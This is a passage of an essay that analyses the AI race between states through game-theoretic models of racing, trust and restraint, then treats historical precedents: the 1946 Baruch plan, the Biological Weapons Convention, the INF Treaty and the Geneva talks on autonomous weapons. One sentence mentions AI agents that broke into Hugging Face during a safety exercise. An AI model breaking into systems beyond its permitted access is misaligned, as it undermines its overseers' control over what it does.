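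Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of how private knowledge can lead to an arms race. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, against 40 American ones, and by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. Perhaps it would have, but a country with so few missiles has a good reason to hide the number from a frightened enemy.

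The atomic bomb is their example of growing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results in open journals. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. They spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test in 1945, despite concern that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller had raised this fear, and his colleagues never entirely stopped worrying about it, even though they had calculated that it was very unlikely. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so its fear of Germany grew at the same time as its confidence in the physics, and we can't tell from this case which made it less cautious. The project also continued after Germany was clearly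 losing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. At full enmity, when neither state knows its capability and both contribute equally to safety, each may take only half the precautions it would take if only the winner's precautions mattered. The revised model seems closer to AI than the original, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, before anyone had won the race.

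A careful state also takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is as careful as itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind a disaster more than autocracies do, because they take more care to avoid casualties in war. That is thin evidence about AI laboratories, but a state only has to believe its rival is careless to have a reason to take fewer precautions. An American official convinced that Beijing will cut corners has a reason to cut some too, and a Chinese official can reason the same way about Washington.

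### When the country behind gambles

Real governments can also wait before using a technology, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this choice. Two states learn about a technology over time. There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period a state may move up one. It can use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. Using the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning but the highest risk of disaster. A state at the top level can use the technology with no risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both states lose 1 if there is a disaster.

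A simpler version with a single decision shows why the state behind may be the dangerous one. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it uses its crude version now, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Compared with waiting, it gains pe − d(1 − e), so the gamble pays when

p/d > (1 − e)/e.

At e = 0.5, the laggard gambles only if it is more likely to win than to cause a disaster. At e = 0.9, it will accept almost nine percentage points of disaster risk for each percentage point it adds to its chance of winning. In the full model, a laggard may also catch up by waiting, which makes it more willing to wait than in these examples.

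Stafford and colleagues conclude that the laggard gambles when enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of success. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can compete with technology it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it doesn't gamble, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. China is a few months behind and has strong models of its own, so it looks more like a laggard with a decent chance than a hopeless one. Stafford and colleagues are wary of concluding that other countries should help one side or hinder the other. They would rather see governments reduce enmity, because in the model a rise in enmity never lowers the risk.

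They also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If using the most powerful version carries a disaster risk below about 17 per cent, both states use it at every stage. Above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back until they are level, and then use a safer version. Reducing the risk from 21 per cent to 16 could therefore make the whole race more dangerous. This is less likely between bitter enemies, who would have used the dangerous version anyway. Large safety improvements help in either case.

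*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that rivals who fall behind take more risks with safety. But its participants were playing a game for points, and a government's decision passes through many more people who might object.

### How much trust restraint needs

Unlike these race models, the trust dilemma lets a state agree to stop. Adding numbers to the game shows how much confidence a state needs in its rival. The table gives one state's payoffs, which are made up for illustration. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

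| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival complies with an agreement to restrain itself. Restraint has an expected payoff of 4p, because it earns nothing if the rival races. Racing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only when p is above 2/3. A state that believes its rival is 60 per cent likely to comply will race, even though its best outcome is for both to show restraint.

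Now suppose the state can detect cheating early enough to restart its own programme before the rival gets far ahead. Being cheated still hurts, but the state's payoff is now 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint becomes better when 4p + 1.5(1 − p) > 2 + p, which requires only p > 1/3. The state can risk restraint with a rival it trusts no more than before, because a mistake does it less harm.

The threshold depends on how much a state gains from restraint if its rival complies, here 4 − 3 = 1, and how much it loses from restraint if the rival cheats, here 2 − 0 = 2. The required probability that the rival complies is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 2/3.

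| Change to the payoffs | Rival must comply with probability above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.67 |
| Being cheated pays 1.5 instead of 0 | 0.33 |
| A race by both pays 1 instead of 2 | 0.50 |
| Racing alone pays 3.9 instead of 3 | 0.95 |
| Racing alone pays 5 instead of 3 | No probability is enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the row above it is almost one. A government can move from one game to the other just by becoming more optimistic about what it could do with a lead. In these terms, the commitment problem would arise if both states expected racing alone to be worth 5 in three years, because they would know that a treaty that suits them today would stop suiting them by then.

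Doubts about a rival also compound. Suppose a state thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival ranks mutual restraint first, and an 80 per cent chance that such a rival would trust it enough to hold back. It then puts the chance of compliance at only 64 per cent, just under the original threshold, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. With early detection, the threshold would be well below 64 per cent, and both would hold back.

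Talking may not solve the problem, despite Fearon's objection that two states which both preferred restraint could simply say so. A state that plans to race still does better if its rival holds back, since it gets 3 instead of 2. It will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends, a point the game theorist Robert Aumann made about games of this kind in 1990. A summit statement in favour of caution should change the estimate of p very little, because making one requires no sacrifice. Letting in an inspector is more informative, because it would hurt a cheat much more.

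### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Reassurance could be enough to produce restraint if the AI race is a trust dilemma, but it is useless if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where only a penalty or a change in the stakes will work.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the AI race between countries is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Their paper is mainly about how cheap AI labour changes an economy in which checking the results is still expensive. In their model of the race, each country's payoff is U = mᵢ − ψmⱼ, where mᵢ is its own standing in AI, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ is the weight it gives to the rivalry. They conclude that competition drives safety down to its minimum.

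Suppose, for example, that racing adds 1 to a country's own standing, whatever its rival does. If both countries race, each ends up with 1 − ψ. When ψ is greater than 1, both are worse off than if neither had raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. There is no dilemma when ψ is less than 1, because both countries are better off in an open race.

The formula can't produce a trust dilemma, whatever the value of ψ. It adds its two terms together, so the rival's choice never affects how much a country gains by racing. In a trust dilemma, racing is worthwhile only if the rival races too. The formula also leaves out any disaster that would hurt both countries. Catalini and colleagues may still be right about AI, but the conclusion of this part of their argument follows from the form of the equation.

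Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion because they count war and the other dangers of a race as harms even to a state that races alone. They assume that states mainly want to survive; a government that wanted to dominate others would rank the outcomes differently. They also argue that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect, because a mutual halt is so much better than a race that a state should accept a good deal of doubt about its rival's compliance.

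The payoffs in the table don't fit this argument. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one cooperates, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should therefore cooperate whatever its rival does, and whether it trusts its rival makes no difference. The 2 and the 0 are probably swapped. If so, a state should cooperate whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is more than one in nine. It would then stay in a treaty even if it believed there was an 88% chance that its rival was breaking it, and it is hard to imagine a defence ministry agreeing to that.

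They also make the general claim that the required confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but this is true only if the payoff for racing alone doesn't rise too. In the earlier table, raising joint restraint from 4 to 10 and racing alone from 3 to 9 leaves the threshold at 2/3. People who expect superintelligence to be enormously powerful usually think it would be enormously valuable to a sole owner, so the two payoffs may well rise together.

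Another example in the same paper points to a much higher threshold. An American government believes that its own superintelligence project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad, so it races. If avoiding the worst case is all it cares about, it will abstain only once it is more than 90 per cent sure that China will hold back. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the 10 per cent leaves out the risks of war and of upheaval at home. Their case therefore depends on how large those risks are, which they don't estimate.

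*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states deploy AI although they expect to lose by it, because going second would be worse. For example, if going first is worth −1 and going second −3, each state tries to go first. The paper says voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. But if no deployment at all is worth 0, both states would prefer that to going first. A pause could then work with the same payoffs, as long as each state believed the other would keep it. This is effectively a trust dilemma, and the paper's argument applies only to pauses that give states no reason to expect each other to comply.

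### A pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that a halt could suit selfish states. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of one. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C. As in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck affects the outcome, and the parameter σ sets how much.

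The results depend on how bad a catastrophe is. The table works out Roussel and colleagues' formulas for two equally capable states.

| Conditions | Each pauses if the other does, from C of about | Each pauses whatever the other does, from C of about |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, little luck** (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, more luck** (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Smaller prize, little luck** (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

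Below the lower figure in each row, both states race. Above the higher figure, both pause without needing assurance. Between the two, they face a trust dilemma and may do either. The model therefore includes both camps' games, and the estimate of C determines which one a state is playing.

An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose the winner takes everything, luck matters little, and one state has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both take the same precautions. The leader will keep a mutual pause however mild the catastrophe, but the laggard will keep it only if C is at least 3.6. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses alone and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". This result supports Aschenbrenner's view that a big lead allows the leader to be cautious, but the same lead can give the other side less reason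 to pause.

Armstrong's enmity parameter, e, already measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster. Roussel and colleagues therefore add less than it appears by letting a catastrophe be worse than losing, which they present as an advance on Armstrong. With W = 1, a C of 1.6 is the same as an enmity of about 0.39, and a C of 8.9 is the same as an enmity of about 0.10. Measured from the payoff for winning, equal states keep a mutual pause once a catastrophe is about 2.6 times as bad as a rival's victory, and they pause without any assurance once it is about ten times as bad. The bigger change from Armstrong is that a state must either pause or race, with no option of being somewhat careful.

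A more serious problem is how the model defines "pause". In the formulas, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. That describes very careful development better than a ban, because a government that signed a real moratorium would give up the prize. Roussel and colleagues list other limits: the game happens only once, a state that loses doesn't keep trying, and both governments put the same value on C.

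The 15 per cent is also a guess. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, but those surveys didn't cover how much of the danger a pause would remove. If the risk is 5 per cent instead, the C needed for equal states to keep a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9 in the winner-takes-all case where luck plays little part.

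They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, citing opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and an executive order that Joe Biden signed that year. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Leaders make the decision in this model, so Trump's optimism about AI matters more than opinion polls.

Other researchers have looked for conditions under which one game turns into the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, allows for profits along the way and for different beliefs about costs and about how soon AGI will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, finds that cooperation could become possible when the model includes risks that build up over time. *Against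 racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues without a formal model that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. This last point applies to any of these games, since a smaller prize makes restraint easier whether or not the rivals trust each other.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

The experiment on falling behind shows how much can depend on one number. In each round, two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely, but only 1 each if both develop safely. If only one develops unsafely, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Game theorists call this kind of game Deadlock. Both players would rather race together than hold back together, so neither has a reason to negotiate mutual restraint.

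The experimenters then add a risk that accumulates for players who develop unsafely. Over a whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each. Two unsafe players can expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk. Joint safety is therefore better only if that risk is above about 13 per cent. At 10 per cent both players do better by racing, while at 20 per cent they are in a dilemma, because both would do better if both were safe. Well-informed people's estimates of the dangers of AI differ by far more than the gap between those two figures. The evidence does not settle which estimate is right, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, includes sliders for readers to enter their own.

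Outsiders also cannot infer a government's payoffs from the fact that it is racing. It may prefer racing, or it may prefer restraint but expect its rival to cheat, and it would build the same data centres either way. Its own officials may disagree about which is true. Its response to a proposed limit is better evidence. A government that refuses a limit even when it could detect cheating early and respond in time probably didn't want the limit. If it accepts the limit but then argues over inspectors' access, it may well have wanted it.

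## Earlier attempts: atomic energy in 1946 and biological weapons in 1972

In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed, five days apart, to rid the world of atomic bombs, but each found the other's plan unacceptable. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Both technologies had peaceful uses that nobody wanted to lose, so these attempts are closer to regulating AI than most arms control is.

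### Two plans for the bomb

At the end of the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to study how to control them. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-in-command, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, for an American plan. The committee's advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished the plan in March.

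The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make reactor fuel and material for bombs, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The report therefore proposed that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself. Any nationally owned plant doing such work would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the report wrongly assumed nobody could turn into a bomb.

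They also planned to spread the authority's plants across many countries, so that if it collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no state would gain much. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, after the authority was running. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied more on transparency and cooperation than on swift punishment.

Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress liked him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose *International Control of Powerful Technology* is the main study of this episode as a precedent for AI, Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's work. On 14 June he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005), then set out a harsher version of the plan. Violators would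 face certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape it. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer on 19 June. His treaty would ban atomic weapons outright and require their destruction within three months.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
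|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the dangerous work** | The UN authority, including all mining | The UN authority, but private firms mine and refine | States |
| **When America gives up its bombs** | In stages, at the end | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months |
| **Who punishes a cheat** | No automatic punishment | The UN, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws, with the veto kept |

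### Who had to go first

The United States would not give up its bombs until inspectors were at work. It had sent most of its army home and counted on the bombs to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Gromyko's timetable would have required it to destroy them without any good way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Moscow objected to the opposite risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the situation to a card game. The Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have obtained the survey results and then withdrawn, losing little. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs in the meantime.

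The survey would also have given the US Air Force a list of targets. This was a reasonable worry, because several American generals argued in these years for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the same argument in at least one speech.

Smaller steps might have helped, but the two sides would have made different kinds of concessions. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had given up, while the Soviet Union could not undo revealing where its mines were. The United States also had secrets that it could not take back once shared, including how few bombs it had.

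In public, the two delegations argued mostly about the veto, which hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty was war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop the other powers from going to war. Acheson and Wallace both criticised Baruch for insisting on this point. By then he had told Americans so often how important it was that he could not easily back down.

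On 30 December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts that the talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and that the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 atomic weapons between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

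### Whether either government wanted an agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. One obstacle was that neither Truman nor Stalin wanted it much. Truman was interested at first, but by mid-1946 Soviet conduct in Iran and Turkey had persuaded him that concessions were useless. Baruch and his team thought they had offered as much as the United States safely could. If Moscow refused, they were content for the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. From then on, both governments negotiated mainly for propaganda.

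The Americans were content because of how long they expected their lead to last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took less than four from the time he began saying so. Two of the government's own science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves knew secrets that his critics did not, and he won arguments by pointing this out. One of those secrets was an effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed to control 97 per cent of the world's uranium output, and he thought the Soviet Union could not exploit the low-grade ore it still had.

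Stalin made the decision on the Soviet side. Historians believe he was set on a bomb from August 1945, had little fear of an arms race and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added: "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Gromyko evidently thought both that Stalin did not want a limit and that he expected his rival to cheat or refuse. Without that expectation, Stalin might have accepted a limit, but the two motives are hard to separate because he never received an offer that would have tested them.

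So the failure of 1946 is weak evidence that rivals who want a limit can't get one. It is better evidence that a government has little reason to take risks for a treaty when it expects to stay ahead for a long time, even though Groves's estimate of twenty years was five times too long.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that even if both governments had wanted the treaty, they would still have needed a form of inspection thorough enough for Washington and safe enough for Moscow, and that such a form often doesn't exist.

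States have rarely agreed to let their rivals inspect everything at any time. This is puzzling because the usual explanation for why states don't disarm is that they fear secret cheating, and a state can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing such inspections. A rival with that much access would notice a violation at once and respond, so it wouldn't need trust.

Their explanation is the transparency-security trade-off: an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. They set this out in a model in which one state could arm secretly and another watches it. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the watcher detects it with probability τ. The effort costs k, and success is worth G more to the cheat than being punished. S is the most that the treaty can offer the state for complying, which it loses once the watcher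 finds out. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating and the right side is what it can expect to gain. A rival has to watch a state more closely if that state can break out of a limit faster. With the invented values S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, the watcher needs to catch at least a third of the secret efforts still under way if each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, and at least seven in eight if the chance is 20 per cent.

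The second condition sets a ceiling on τ. Closer inspection gives the watcher more military information, and at some point the watcher would gain more by using it to attack or arm than by keeping the treaty. Suppose this happens once inspections can catch 60 per cent of efforts. A treaty could then work in the first example, if inspections caught between 33 and 60 per cent of efforts, but no treaty could work in the second. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, there would be no ceiling, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

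A state's refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating when the inspectors might also be spies, as happened in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but he went on obstructing UN inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the offices of the agency that guarded him. The CIA had agents in some inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, so he had reason to keep inspectors away from the places where he slept. American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

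States have had more success limiting weapons they could count from outside. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch it in the dockyard. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown the French how few supplies the British had left. Negotiations for a freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos.

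Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the 1946 dispute well in one respect, since it is hard to imagine an inspection that would have satisfied the US Air Force without terrifying Stalin. But the model also assumes that each state knows how fast the other can arm, and Groves's estimate shows how badly a government can misjudge this. Coe and Vaynman argue that people who want superiority should prefer a treaty because it secures superiority more cheaply. That works only if the rival accepts that it is the weaker state, and Stalin intended to catch up.

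### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The spread of biological weapons could also help poorer states threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins for use as weapons, but permits any type and quantity that has a peaceful or protective purpose, such as making vaccines.

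The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. That veto was more useful to a violator than the veto over punishment that Baruch had tried to remove in 1946, because it could block an investigation and leave other governments with only suspicions.

The United States had already decided to give up biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did, so it lost little by signing the convention. As in the trust dilemma, it therefore needed little confidence in Soviet compliance. This helps explain why the two sides made a deal that seems to contradict the theory of Coe and Vaynman, who do not discuss it. Under their theory, there should have been no deal, because spies and satellites could not tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. Restraint on atomic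 bombs required the Americans to give up much more, and so would restraint on frontier AI, if it is anywhere near as powerful as both governments believe.

The Soviet Union signed the convention but was expanding its weapons programme before the convention took effect. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other civilian products but secretly developed weapons alongside the army's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed about 30,000 people at some forty sites. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that was designed to make 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months if war came. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found in their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that Western governments had understood very little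 of this at the time.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Alibek, one shift had taken out a clogged air filter and the next started the machinery without it. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later took a team to the city to check. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team reported at least 66 deaths. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on 2 April, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

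Even after a leak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million, outsiders could not be sure whether the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty. They learned the scale of its biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who reached Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. In 1992, as president of Russia, he admitted that the military had caused it and ordered an end to the programme.

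Alibek and many of his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites with a Soviet delegation and found them derelict or converted. For nearly twenty years, the absence of inspectors had helped to hide the Soviet programme and had made it easier for its staff to believe they needed it. Fear was only part of the reason for the programme, because Soviet scientists had also persuaded their leaders that new genetic engineering techniques would produce better weapons. A government that finds such weapons attractive may cheat even when its rival is honest.

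The convention had no inspection system, and diplomats spent six years from 1995 negotiating one. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept short visits to some of them, with fuller investigations if someone alleged a violation. The United States rejected the draft that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would not catch cheats and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk.

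These are the two halves of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A state can hide a weapons programme in an ordinary laboratory and clean up before inspectors arrive, so brief visits to declared sites would reveal little about a determined cheat. But American drug companies feared that even brief visits would expose their trade secrets, and the government had secrets too. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from parts on open sale to see whether terrorists could. Officials called this work defensive, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed. George W. Bush's administration also disliked binding treaties in general, so the trade-off may have given it a good reason to do what it already wanted to do.

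### Missiles that inspectors could count

The INF Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by the middle of 1991, while each side's inspectors watched the other. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because the missile launchers could move at night.

In the early 1980s the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American stealth technology. Coe and Vaynman describe how negotiators narrowed the demand in a second round of talks, from 1985. Each side would post inspectors permanently outside only one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant also made a permitted long-range missile, so a sensor there would show whether a departing missile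 was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted one worked. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The inspections could have missed a few hidden missiles, but these would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Donald Trump withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, citing the Russian missile and complaining that China had never joined and was building large numbers of such weapons. The inspections had worked in the 1990s, but they couldn't make either government want to keep the treaty thirty years later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty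 with two other abandoned treaties that had helped to stabilise relations between East and West.

### Where AI resembles these weapons

A finished AI model is hard to eliminate for the same reason as a biological weapon. Someone who keeps a vial of anthrax can grow a new stockpile, and someone who keeps a copy of a model can run it again, so destroying the known copies proves very little. Training a frontier model is more like making the material for a nuclear bomb. Coe and Vaynman point out that the plants that make this material are large, few and slow, while turning it into weapons is quick and can be hidden among ordinary explosives tests. A treaty is therefore easier to check while the material is being made. Most proposals for checking an AI treaty similarly depend on monitoring training, which takes place in large data centres full of scarce chips.

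Groves was right that a bomb needed a scarce material, uranium, and that the United States controlled most of the known supply, but he underestimated what a determined rival could do with poor ore. Someone who counts chips today could likewise underestimate what a rival could do with better software or a hidden factory.

Governments controlled almost everything about atomic energy in the 1940s, and its civilian value was still a hope. Zaidi and Dafoe list both as differences from AI, which private firms are developing and selling across the economy. Banning AI would be expensive even if compliance were easy to check. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, between the world wars. This would have limited tanks and required hardly any inspection, but nobody would have accepted the economic cost. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use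 Deception*, describe the general problem that states want to limit a weapon without losing the civilian uses of its technology.

Katzke and Futerman relay an account in which two things determine how hard a dual-use technology is to control. One is how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses. The other is how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy, because inspectors of a deeply integrated technology will see more of what the country wants to keep secret. Missiles are easy to identify as military and are not deeply integrated. Military uses of germs are hard to tell from civilian ones. AI in general has the same problem and is also deeply integrated.

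Private ownership could make inspection somewhat safer, since a company's data centre reveals less about a country's defences than a missile factory does. The advantage disappears if its machines also run software for the army or an intelligence agency. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military work away from the largest training sites, which would be cheap if governments did it early. Companies would still worry about theft, as the drug firms did in 2001, and with better reason, because a visitor who copied a model would have the whole product. The United States may also feel it has less to gain than China from staying closed. During the Cold War it believed the Soviets already learned a great deal from its openness, so it pressed for inspections and they resisted.

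The great powers failed to agree in 1946 even though their diplomats had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but public fear did get a proposal as radical as Oppenheimer's considered. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and researchers' warnings about accidents rest on arguments that many officials find far-fetched.

The kind of limit matters as much as the kind of inspection. Coe and Vaynman observe that a ceiling of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because one hidden bomb gives a state a much larger advantage when its rival has none. By the same reasoning, a ceiling that left both countries with strong AI might be easier to police than a complete halt. But this reasoning holds for nuclear weapons partly because extra ones add little once a state can be sure of retaliating, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having.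 If a small excess over the ceiling could start the runaway growth that Good described, the ceiling would need as much inspection as a ban.

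## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss rules for weapons that choose their own targets, a far narrower limit than a ban on powerful AI. In November 2026, after a week of argument, they gave themselves two more years to draft the rules and left open whether they would be binding. Most of the proposals would let armies keep building many kinds of autonomous weapons, so the states that resisted rejected limits much milder than the plans of 1946.

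### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and a drone steered by remote control isn't autonomous, however advanced it is. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and few governments object to those. The argument is mainly about weapons that search a wide area for people or vehicles to attack.

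The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, including ones on landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

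The parties agreed in 2013 to take up the subject. They held three informal meetings of experts and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Support grows killer robots ban* (2018) reports that most participating states in 2018 wanted to keep some human control over the use of force, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any new treaty. In 2021 the parties could agree only on ten more days of talks. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* blames Russia and the United States in particular for this outcome.

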